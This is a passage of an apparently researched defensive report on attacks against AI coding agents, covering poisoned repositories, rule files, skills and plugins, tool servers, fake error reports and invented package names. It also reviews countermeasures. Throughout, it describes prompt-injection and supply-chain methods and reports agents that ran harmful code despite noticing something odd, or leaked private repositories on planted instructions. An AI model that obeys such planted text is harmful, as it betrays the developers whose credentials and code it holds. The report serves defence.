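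Getting the model from the original developer and verifying the hash removes the route that *Poison with Style* needs, and scanning can catch some of the flaws that could have entered earlier. Neither protects against a rare trigger in the pretraining data that leads to a command or an unusual flaw. Hu and colleagues therefore regard controls on the agent's actions as the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger, the agent must still issue a command before it can do harm on the machine, and a sandbox or an approval step can block that command. Insecure code is harder to stop this way, because the agent is supposed to write code.

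## Letting an agent work in a repository that may be poisoned

An agent running on a sound model can still do harm if someone has poisoned the repository it works in. The repository may contain text that the agent follows as instructions, or code that the agent runs while installing, building or testing the project. Harmful code in a test file, for example, can do damage even if the model ignores all planted instructions.

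### Harmful code that runs during ordinary tasks

In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues published CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), a benchmark that measures how often agents run such code. They took 20 real open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, and added code that would send a secret from the machine to an outside server. They then gave an agent one of four tasks: set up the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature.

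The researchers also varied the style of the request (four styles) and the guidance the agent loaded: none, ordinary skills and rules, or the same with security rules added. They tested all 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations on each of the 20 projects with two ways of placing the harmful code, for a total of 1,920 runs. The agent was Codex with GPT-5.4, and it could run any command without asking. An attack succeeded if the secret reached the server. A second language model judged from each transcript whether the agent had warned the user. In a sample of 192 runs, it made six mistakes, but they cancelled out, so it counted as many warnings as the human reviewers did.

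| Task | Where the harmful code was | Successful attacks (95% interval) | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% (41.1–50.0%) | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | Build configuration | 24.9% (21.2–28.9%) | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% (11.9–18.2%) | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% (6.4–11.5%) | 1.3% |

The paper calls this a 4.5-fold difference between tasks, but its own rates give 45.5 / 8.6 = 5.3.

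The poisoned file was a test file when agents ran tests, added features or fixed bugs, so the differences among these tasks come from what the agent did. An agent asked to run the tests usually runs the whole suite, while one fixing a bug runs fewer tests and often never executes the poisoned file. Setup is harder to compare with these tasks because both the task and the type of file changed.

Two runs on axios, a JavaScript networking library, show how the task affects what an agent notices. Asked to set up the project, the agent examined the configuration file, found a suspicious installation step and warned the user before running it. When it was asked to run the tests instead, it read the poisoned test file, treated it as part of the test infrastructure and kept rerunning the suite until the tests passed.

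Reading the file first seems to help with setup but not with tests. In the setup runs without added guidance, the attack succeeded 26.4% of the time when the agent had read the poisoned file. The published percentages imply that it succeeded in about 11 of the 22 runs where the agent had not. In test runs the pattern reversed, and the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time when the agent had read the file and in about 12 of 44 runs when it had not. An agent probably opens a test file because it is working on that part of the suite, so it is also more likely to run the file. Reading the file surely doesn't make it more dangerous.

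Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs that had no added guidance, using other agents and models. Running tests was the riskiest task in every case, but the attack success rate varied. It was 44.7% for Codex with GPT-5.4, 41.9% for Codex with GPT-5.5, 13.1% for OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and 12.2% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. These figures are a poor basis for choosing an agent, because one that gives up early may never reach the harmful code. The paper's inventory of runs lists a task completion rate of 36.8% for Codex with GPT-5.4 and 20.6% for OpenCode. Claude Code completed no tasks in 610 runs, which suggests a fault in the set-up or the scoring.

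### Why security rules produced warnings but stopped few attacks

The security rules in CIPR included not executing unverified code and asking before making network requests. Adding these to the ordinary skills and rules raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate went from 25.5% to 22.3%, almost the same as the 22.6% for agents with no added guidance, and the confidence intervals overlap.

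Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often came while the harmful code was running or after it had finished. A script can send out a password within a second of starting, so a warning in the agent's final summary helps the investigation but does not prevent the theft. The rules were also only text in the agent's context, and nothing in the harness stopped a command when the agent failed to follow them. The additional warnings occurred in fewer than 5 runs in 100, so they could not have prevented many attacks even if all had come in time.

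The effect of security rules may depend on the task. When the paper's results are averaged over the four styles of request, successful attacks on setup fell from 26.3% to 18.8% with security rules, while warnings rose from 31.3% to 42.5%. For bug fixing, successful attacks rose slightly, from 9.6% to 11.9%. Each average covers only about 160 runs, so even the fall for setup could be due to chance. A real effect on setup would make sense, though, because an agent that checks a configuration file before installing anything can still act on a suspicion.

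Zhu and colleagues recommend that the harness block execution as soon as the agent raises an alert. They also recommend that a stronger check examine configuration and test files before they run. This check matters more for test runs, where agents seldom raised an alert.

The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Attacks succeeded in 20.5% of runs with terse, vague requests and in 25.8% with the standard wording. The paper offers two contradictory explanations. Its main results section suggests that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and so discover the poisoned files. In its case study, on a keyboard firmware project, the terse request instead led the agent to do less. The agent ran two test commands, compared with six after the standard request, and stopped before reaching the harmful code.

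The case study fits the other data better. In the runs without added guidance, agents given terse requests read the poisoned file about as often as agents given the standard wording (82.5% compared with 83.9%) and gave slightly fewer warnings (10.6% compared with 11.8%). Vague requests are therefore no defence, because the safety comes from the agent leaving work undone. The results also give little support to the paper's proposal that harnesses rewrite requests in a standard, well-specified form, since attacks succeeded more often with the standard wording than with two of the three alternatives.

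### When the attacker can rehearse

The harmful code in CIPR was the same for every agent. But an attacker can test attacks on the commercial agent the victim uses and publish only those that work. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Horse*, automated this process and made 536 attempts, of which 384 succeeded. The 384 successful repositories form TrojanBench, a benchmark published in October 2026 that covers nine programming languages.

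| Harness and model | Data theft | File destruction | Tampering | Planting a backdoor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's harness, V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |

These rates are not directly comparable with CIPR's, so they don't show that agents became more vulnerable between August and October. Each CIPR run tested a fixed attack once. Each attempt by Yang and colleagues was a series of trials, averaging about eight for data theft and five for backdoors. Their system revised the attack after failures, and the attempt counted as a success if any version worked. Even without revision, an attack with an independent one-in-eight chance of success per trial would succeed at least once in eight trials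 66% of the time. An agent with a 65% rate here could therefore be safer against a single attack than one with a 45% rate in CIPR.

The researchers then ran each successful repository on the other agents. Data-theft attacks developed against Claude Code succeeded on the other three agents 78.6% of the time on average, while those developed against the others succeeded on Claude Code only 32.3% of the time. Attacks that get past a more careful agent seem to work widely, so an organisation cannot assume it is safe just because it uses an agent the attacker did not test. These rates come from repositories that had already succeeded against at least one agent, so they do not measure how often a typical poisoned repository succeeds.

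In TrojanBench, which covers 12 models, the choice of model affected the attack success rate more than the choice of harness. Changing the model within one harness moved the average rate by 22 to 31 points, while changing the harness around one model moved it by at most 9.1 points. Opus 4.8 stayed between 27.6% and 29.4% in every harness. Newer or larger models were not always safer. In DeepSeek's harness, V4-Pro had a higher rate than V4-Flash (61.4% and 53.6%), whereas GLM-5.3 had roughly half the rate of GLM-5.2.

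Yang and colleagues conclude that vendors should invest in safer models, not only in protections built into the harness. A buyer can reasonably give weight to the model. But the experiment compared four existing harnesses with each other, so it is no reason to neglect limits on what an agent can reach, because even a completely deceived agent cannot send data over a connection it does not have.

### Instruction files as a way in

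Instruction files let an outsider give the agent instructions directly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your AI, My Shell* with the AIShellJack framework. Its 314 planted instructions cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They put each instruction into a coding rule file and opened a real project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot. In the main tests, they asked the assistant to refactor the code according to the rules. Both assistants could run commands without approval.

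The attacks succeeded 66.9% to 84.1% of the time across five projects when Cursor chose the model automatically. On one of those projects, the researchers also compared assistants and models, and success rates ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor's automatic choice. A command that only partly matched the attacker's aim could count as a success, but when two researchers checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the harmful action in full.

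The developer's request made little difference to whether the attack worked. For each of five requests, including one to rewrite a README file, between 15 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeded. The wording of the planted text had a much larger effect, with results ranging from 0 to 19 out of 20. A team that sees its agent ignore one crude instruction therefore has little evidence that the agent would ignore others.

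The models and assistants date from mid-2025, and Liu and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's products. The underlying weakness may persist in newer products. Ye and colleagues found that models that ignored an ordinary planted command often complied when the text imitated a more trusted source. The harness already presents an instruction file as guidance, so text planted there doesn't need to imitate a trusted source.

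Taking away the command line did not solve the problem either. In another 314 tests, Liu and colleagues planted instructions to write the harmful commands into the project's source code. The assistant did so in 277 of them (88.2%), producing code that would run the next time the developer started the program. Such code can remain in the project even after someone deletes the poisoned instruction file.

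The planted text may affect the code an agent writes without mentioning commands at all. SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* reports Pillar Security's finding that malicious rule files can make assistants generate code with backdoors and other vulnerabilities.

Attacks through settings files depend even less on the model's behavior. The security firm Tenable points out that a project's settings can make Claude Code run a command every time a developer opens a session, and that such files rarely get the review that production code does. Harnesses usually require the developer to confirm first that they trust the project. However, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned configuration file run code before the confirmation request appeared, and lists similar flaws in Cursor and Copilot.

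### Two demonstrations with harmless-looking requests

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026), from Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, demonstrates an attack that relies on an agent both obeying text and running code. The researchers asked Claude Code to get a freshly copied project running. It installed the requirements, met an error and followed the fix suggested in the error message. The fix started a setup script, which fetched a value from the internet and executed it. This gave the attacker a command line with the developer's own access, including any passwords and keys stored in the environment.

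The harmful command was never in the repository, and the attacker could change it at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history. But the script that executed whatever it fetched was in the repository, and a careful reviewer or a scanning rule could flag that script, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in saying that no scanner would catch the attack. They are right to advise that agents show what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything they download, and that developers treat setup steps in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code.

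In a mid-2026 demonstration called Friendly Fire, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, attacked agents assigned defensive work. Researchers altered a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up geographic coordinates, and asked the agents only to perform security testing on it. The documentation recommended a checking script included in the project, and the script started a disguised harmful program. The agents ran the script without asking the user.

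The attack worked on Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools were in modes where a classifier reviews actions and refers only the risky ones to a person. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code. Both models ran the program anyway, just as agents in CIPR continued after noticing something odd.

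AI Now says that the attack succeeded "numerous times", but neither it nor Hall and Engelbrecht give a success rate. Both demonstrations therefore show that an attack is possible with an ordinary request, but not how often it would work. A request for security testing also leaves the agent free to run tools. A request to read the code and execute nothing might be safer, but only a harness that withholds the command line can enforce that limit.

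AI Now recommends that organisations with safety-critical operations keep agents away from all untrusted data if the agents can execute arbitrary code or reach critical systems. Few software teams could follow this fully, because almost every project contains outside packages, but it works as a rule for a first look at a stranger's repository.

### Which repositories to admit

Popularity is weak evidence that a repository is safe. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which attackers published malicious versions of the popular package axios, as well as research on campaigns that buy fake stars, GitHub's sign of approval. A project's real maintainer can also add harmful instructions. AI Now cites the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, who told agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code noticed the instructions and stopped, but some other agents did not.

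It is more useful to admit a particular version of a repository for a particular kind of work.

| Repository | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The organisation's own code, with review of every change | Read, edit, build and test within its normal limits |
| A known outside project, at a version somebody has checked | Build and test on a disposable machine without company credentials |
| An unfamiliar project or an outsider's pull request | Read only, without a command line, until somebody has checked what would run |

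The organisation should record the exact commit it checked, because the next update may come from an intruder. Even the same commit can behave differently later, as the 0DIN demonstration shows. If installing or testing a project downloads and runs something, the organisation has to check the download too, or use a machine whose loss it can accept.

The organisation's own repositories belong in the top row only if outsiders' changes actually go through review. An agent that examines a pull request before anyone has accepted it is working on a stranger's code, even if the organisation owns the repository.

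### Who may change instruction files

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, argue that defenders must widen their definition of a malicious file to account for the files coding agents trust. An instruction file deserves at least as much protection as code that handles passwords. A named group of maintainers should approve every change to instruction files, rule files and agent settings, and the repository should block merges without their approval. Reviewers need a viewer that shows invisible characters, which can hide text from a person but not from a model.

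The agent should not be able to edit these files without approval, because a planted instruction could otherwise carry over from one session to the next. Other programs can change the files too. NVIDIA's AI red team used a malicious dependency to overwrite the guidance that Codex reads, and did so during the project's build. Comparing the files with their approved versions after installation and before each session would catch this. Tools should also ask developers to approve a project's settings again whenever those settings change, since some ask only once.

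For an outside repository, the safest default is to load the organisation's own instruction files and none of the repository's. The agent can still open the repository's files as ordinary documents, so their text can still do harm, but the harness would otherwise load the instruction files as instructions. Developers who want rules from a public collection can read them first and copy only the lines they need. Installable extensions carry the same danger and often include their own code.

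### When to read before running

Before an agent sets up a project for the first time, somebody should read the build configuration and each script it calls to find out what the setup will execute. Anything that downloads and runs further code, sends data out or touches files outside the project needs an explanation. An agent can do much of this reading, provided it has no command line or credentials. Its verdict should not be the only check. AI Now's researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the altered library contained planted instructions, and both missed them.

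The same check should happen again when an agent is about to follow a repair step from an error message or a README mid-task. Such steps look routine, and a developer who has already approved the installation will probably approve them too. The developer can learn almost nothing from a script's name alone, so the harness should also show the script's contents in the approval prompt.

The same rule applies to running tests, although many teams treat this as harmless and let agents do it without asking. Test code runs with the agent's access, so it can read any file or open any connection that the agent can. An organisation that would not let a stranger run a program on a developer's laptop should not let an agent run that stranger's tests there.

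Bug fixing needs the same care despite its 8.6% rate in CIPR. Agents normally run tests to confirm a fix, and the rate is low partly because the agents in CIPR ran so little of the test suite. A team that tells its agent to run the full suite after every fix should expect a risk closer to that of the test-running task. Tests on outside code should run in a sandbox with no credentials and no open network connection.

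## Vetting plugins, skills, tool servers and packages

An agent working in a vetted repository may still load skills, plugins and tool servers written by strangers, and install packages from public registries. Each of these can put text into the agent's context, run code on the machine, or both.

| Extension | What it adds to the context | What it may run |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A description, then full instructions and example code when a task calls for the skill | Its own scripts, and any example code the agent copies and executes |
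| Tool server | The name and description of every tool it offers, then the result of each call | Its own program, on the developer's machine or the provider's |
| Plugin | Whatever its skills and tool servers add, plus any rules and commands | The same, plus hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set moments |
| Package | Usually nothing, unless the agent reads its documentation or error messages | Installation scripts, and its code whenever the project runs |

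Plugins deserve the most suspicion because one installation can bring in skills, tool servers and packages. Red Hat (2026) points out that each part of a Claude Code plugin has the user's full permissions. A skill can invoke a command that calls a script that contacts a tool server, although the user agreed only to the installation. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) introduces a common format, published with OpenAI, Microsoft and others, that lets one package work in every compatible agent. A harmful plugin in this format could therefore reach the users of several agents.

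A tool's description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool. The harness normally puts the descriptions of all available tools near the top of the context, so the model reads any instruction in them at every step. In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a description on one tool server could change how an agent used an email tool on another, trusted server. An approval prompt for the email tool would not show where the change came from.

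### What happened when agents loaded poisoned skills

In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (April 2026), Qu, Deng and colleagues tested 1,070 poisoned skills on eight combinations of harness and model. The skills mostly avoided suspicious orders and instead carried the harmful content in example code and configuration templates, which agents tend to copy as they would official documentation. In each test, the researchers asked the agent to process a file with the skill. They assumed the agent had already loaded the skill, so their rates do not include the chance that a developer would find and install it.

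| Harness and model | Ran the harmful code | Wrote or ran it | Runs that failed with an error | Ran it, leaving out failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 16.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 33.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% |
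| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 27.0% | 64.5% | 71.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 11.6% | 61.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 14.0% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, excludes runs that failed for technical reasons. The published rates count those runs as unsuccessful attacks. The correction matters most for Codex and for OpenHands with MiniMax, because more than 60% of their runs failed this way. Codex looks nearly as safe as Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 only when the failed runs are included. The corrected rates assume that attacks would have succeeded equally often in the failed runs, but it is not known whether they would have.

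The abstract compares success rates of 11.6% to 33.5% with 0% for skills that contained explicit orders. But the first range includes runs in which the agent wrote the harmful code without running it, while the 0% counts only execution and comes from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 alone. When both are measured this way, the rates are 2.3% and 0%. Code that the agent writes but doesn't run can still do damage later, as in the AIShellJack tests.

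Qu and colleagues also conclude that a well-trained model makes the harness's protections nearly redundant. Their evidence is that only five of the skills that Sonnet 4.6 refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands, which had no such protections, compared with 219 for GLM-4.7. But Sonnet ran 115 skills in total in OpenHands, up from 25 in Claude Code. In Claude Code, it must have written the harmful code for most of the additional skills without running it. The harness seems to have mattered for both models, though the two harnesses differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

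A scanner that examined the skills without running them caught 90.7%. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past a model, or 2.5% of the full set. Because every skill in the set was harmful, the test could not measure the false-alarm rate, which a company scanning thousands of mostly harmless skills would need to know. The skills that succeeded tended to look like routine set-up work. Of the 25 that Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code, 18 changed configuration or the sources from which a project gets its software.

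The researchers reported four vulnerabilities, and the vendors confirmed all of them and fixed two. In Codex, the agent had changed the package installer's settings to point to an attacker's server. The sandbox allowed this because the settings file was in a folder the agent could write to, and the change remained after the session ended. OpenHands added a warning to its system message that repository content is untrusted, and the agent then refused all three attacks that had previously worked. Three cases are weak evidence that a warning works, and a similar one failed in the Agentjacking tests described below.

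### Plugin4Shell: a pinned version that nobody checked

Plugins usually come from a marketplace, a catalogue that records where to download each one. The marketplace can pin a plugin to a reviewed version by recording that version's commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact state of the code. Users should then not receive any later changes the plugin's owner makes.

In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. According to its *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the pinned version but never verified what they received. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code while the agent still reported the reviewed version. The attacker could be a dishonest author or someone who had taken over a maintainer's account. The developer did not have to click anything.

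The vendors had wrongly assumed that requesting a version was enough to get it. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic added the fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Google will not fix Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. Digital Matters, in *Plugin4Shell* (2026), found no reported fix for Copilot as of 27 September. It also noted that Anthropic's release notes did not mention the fix, so a team that uses the notes to decide when to update could easily have skipped that version.

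AIR argues that a marketplace cannot close this gap completely, because the agent itself resolves the pin. The company sells a marketplace product, but its argument is sound. Its account also includes a useful stopgap for Copilot users, which is to accept only plugins hosted on GitHub. This weakens the version of the attack that affects Copilot but does not help Gemini CLI users.

### Agentjacking: harmful text through a legitimate tool

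Pinning and verifying a tool server protects only its code, and the server may still return text written by strangers. In June 2026, the security firm Tenet demonstrated this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry include a public key so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anybody can use the key to submit a false report. Tenet submitted reports containing a command presented as Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked an agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the reports through Sentry's tool server and ran the command with the developer's permissions.

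Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Tenet's attack, which used false error reports, had an 85% success rate in tests on agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The firm also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because they had a usable public key, which Sentry documents as safe to publish. An organisation is at risk only if it has also connected an agent to its error reports, so the number at risk may be lower. Agents at more than 100 organisations did act on the false reports, which is stronger evidence that the problem exists outside a laboratory.

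The mistake was to assume that data from a trusted tool is trustworthy. Sentry's server passed on the reports correctly but could not distinguish real errors from fake ones. Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one string, which an attacker can avoid by writing something else.

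Telling the agents to distrust outside data did not help either. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Barak Sternberg of Tenet thinks this is because the agent treats the false fix as the result of its own investigation, so the warning never seems to apply. That explanation is plausible, but the tests did not establish it.

No complete fix exists, so the remedy for now is to limit what a deceived agent can do. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* notes that Tenet released a tool for this called Agent-JackStop. Forkast describes hardening settings for Cursor and Claude Code that block every network connection not on an approved list, require approval for commands and keep the agent away from stored credentials. The approved list is the main control because it blocks the download of the attacker's package and the theft of data. A company that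 does not need automatic error fixing can also avoid connecting Sentry to any agent that can run commands.

### From a public issue to a private repository

GitHub's official tool server, which Willison used as his example of a dangerous combination, had a related weakness that Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025. Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue on a public repository. When the repository's owner asked an agent to look at the open issues, the agent followed the planted instructions, read the owner's private repositories and published details from them in a public pull request.

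Every tool worked as designed. The mistake was to assume that one login could safely cover public and private repositories in the same session. GitHub allowed access to the private code because the owner had permission to read it. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone, and recommended that an agent work with only one repository per session.

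GitHub later added an optional lockdown mode that withholds text in public repositories unless the person who wrote it has permission to change the code. This blocks the demonstrated attack, but it also hides customers' bug reports, which the agent often needs. A login restricted to the repository in question is a better fix for most teams, because the agent can still read a hostile issue but cannot open the private code.

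### Packages whose names models invent

Language models sometimes write code that depends on a package that does not exist. Normally the installation fails and somebody notices the mistake. If an attacker has registered the invented name in the public registry, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) is the most thorough measurement of how often models invent package names. The study used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package names in the samples, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The average rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

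An invented name is useful to an attacker only if a model produces it again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared every time for 43% of the prompts and never reappeared for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by querying the model, without access to the victim.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones probably invent fewer names, especially when the agent can search the registry first. A search is a weak safeguard, though, because it will also find a name that an attacker has already registered. A package's age, owner and links to a known project are better evidence of legitimacy than its existence.

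Tencent (2026) describes a related risk that would remain even if models recalled package names more accurately. It calls packages that enter a project through the agent's decisions "ghost dependencies". An attacker can study which packages a particular model tends to choose for a given kind of task, then exploit a known flaw in one of them or try to poison it. Blocking unknown names would not catch such a package, because it may be real and popular. Tencent found the problem to be widespread in agents' ordinary work and offers a tool that checks the agent's choice before the command runs.

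### An admission procedure

The procedure starts with an approved list that the harness enforces. Developers may install only the extensions on it, and the agent may download packages only from an internal mirror, a company-run copy of approved packages. This would have kept out nearly all packages with invented names, and also the poisoned skills unless a reviewer approved them. It would not have stopped Plugin4Shell, Agentjacking or the GitHub case, because in each the victim was using an extension they had good reason to approve. The main drawback is delay. If a request takes two weeks, developers will look for ways around the list, so the company needs a named person who answers within a day or two.

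GitHub's managed settings can restrict plugins to chosen marketplaces, and a separate list approves tool servers by address, command or name. An address or command identifies a server better than a name, because another program could use the same name. Teams with approved exceptions can add to the company's settings, so an administrator should check the list that applies to each team. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* describes a setting, introduced in November 2026, that blocks skills, hooks and tool servers unless they come from plugins or managed settings. It is off by default, and plugins can still come from anywhere unless the company also restricts marketplaces.

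The company then has to pin each approved extension to a specific version and verify that the installed files match it. This check would have stopped Plugin4Shell. Updating Claude Code and Codex adds it with almost no effort. For agents without a fix, the company can copy the reviewed files into its own repository and install from there, which requires some storage and maintenance but means that installation no longer depends on the original owner. Molecule AI quotes similar advice from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, which recommends checking signatures both at installation and at every start. The company cannot pin a tool server that runs on somebody else's machines, but it can at least save the tool descriptions and block the server if they change.

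Reviewers should read the descriptions, instructions, examples and templates as carefully as the code. Reading the descriptions would have exposed the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025, which a review of the code alone could have missed. Reviewers can run a scanner first, since it caught nine in ten of the poisoned skills. A person then has to look for the kind of skill it missed, such as one described as a document editor that changes where the project gets its packages. Reviewing a small skill may take half an hour, and a plugin with several servers may take a day or more.

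Having several models examine each skill may reduce the work of vetting. In Claude Code, only 17 of the 1,070 poisoned skills got past all three models, compared with 144 for Sonnet 4.6, the best single model. About five would have got through if the models' mistakes had been independent, so the models evidently miss some of the same skills. But the models in that experiment were carrying out tasks, not reviewing skills. Rejecting a skill when any model objects will also produce more false alarms.

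In the Agentjacking case, reading the server's code and descriptions would have revealed nothing wrong, so reviewers also have to check who can write the data that a tool returns. Sternberg recommends starting by mapping where agents operate and which of their tools carry data from outside the company. A small team could perhaps do this in an afternoon, and it would have flagged both Sentry and public GitHub issues.

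Those tools need the tightest limits on access. In the GitHub case, a login restricted to one repository would have kept the private code out of reach. In Agentjacking, a list of permitted network addresses would have prevented much of the damage, provided that it excluded public package registries. GitHub (2026) has extended Copilot's sandbox to local tool servers that support it, and administrators can make the sandbox compulsory. With these limits, the company has more logins to manage, and some tasks fail until somebody grants access. An agent confined to one repository also cannot make a change that spans several.

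Every update needs another review, because approving one version gives little assurance about the next. AIR reports that 925 skills in use could be hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. An unreviewed update from such a repository could contain anything. Reviewers can save time by reading only the changes, but they should review the whole extension again if it has a new owner, hook or network destination.

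The same queue also delays security fixes, so updates to the agent itself should go through a separate, faster process. A company that held back Claude Code for the usual review in June 2026 would have remained vulnerable to the Plugin4Shell flaw for longer, and nothing in the release notes would have indicated that the update was urgent.

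## Getting the agent to ignore planted instructions

Agentjacking worked through a tool that the developer had good reason to approve, so choosing extensions carefully does not keep strangers' text out of the agent's context. Developers have tried to stop agents from obeying such text by training the model to rank instructions by source, marking untrusted text, filtering it with a second model, or deciding the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. Only the last method can give a guarantee, but coding is one of the tasks it suits least.

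### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. Its remedy is to train the model to side with the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the ranking OpenAI now uses, which runs from system to developer to user to tool output. They define it as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, taking the roles in falling order of priority. Then

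Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains any response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only when it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix the parser and change nothing else, and a customer's report contains an instruction to edit the build settings. The agent can't follow both, so it ignores the instruction in the report. But if the developer only asks for the crash to be fixed, the agent can fix it and edit the build settings too. Under a literal reading of the rule, it would then follow the planted instruction. Well-trained models often ignore such instructions anyway, but it's safer to state in the request, or in the developer-level instructions, what the agent must leave alone.

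Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow higher-ranked instructions when lower-ranked messages conflict with them. A second model kept writing new lower-ranked messages to attack its latest version, and a short program checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people adapted their attacks to the model, it resisted 88.2% of them, up from 63.8%. The model lost little general ability, although its responses beat those of an older OpenAI model less often (66% of the time, down from 71%).

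At 88.2% resistance, about one attack in eight still succeeds. Newer models are still vulnerable. The most robust one in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) resisted only 66% of attacks when the attacker had the largest number of tries.

Ranking also depends on the harness labeling every source correctly because, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), training makes a model give more weight to whatever appears under a privileged label. Codex gives the guidance it gathers the same role as the developer's request, so a planted instruction in a repository's AGENTS.md may rank as high as that request. Ranking then gives the model no reason to reject it.

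### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Marking untrusted text doesn't require retraining the model. In spotlighting, described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the harness marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model. In sandwiching, the harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both methods are inexpensive, but they depend on the marks changing how the model treats the text. Ye and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that they will, since the models tested relied more on a text's style than on its role label.

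A filter is a second model, usually a small classifier, that reads each item before the agent does. If the filter detects a planted instruction, the harness removes the item, stops the agent or alerts a person. Nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections.

Suppose a company's agents read one million items in a month, of which 100 contain planted instructions. The filter detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items.

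- True alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alerts that are true: 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

Only about one alert in 106 is genuine, and five attacks raise no alert. Reviewing the month's alerts at 30 seconds each would take a person 84 hours, and by the end that person would probably be dismissing them unread. If the harness deletes flagged items automatically, the agents lose nearly 10,000 harmless items, including some they need. For half the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,500.

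That is hard to achieve in repositories, because setup guides, error messages and code comments contain many harmless instructions to run something. The 95% detection rate is also optimistic, because it applies to attacks like those in the filter's test set. An attacker can reword a planted instruction until the filter misses it, which lowers the detection rate without reducing false alarms.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

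*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

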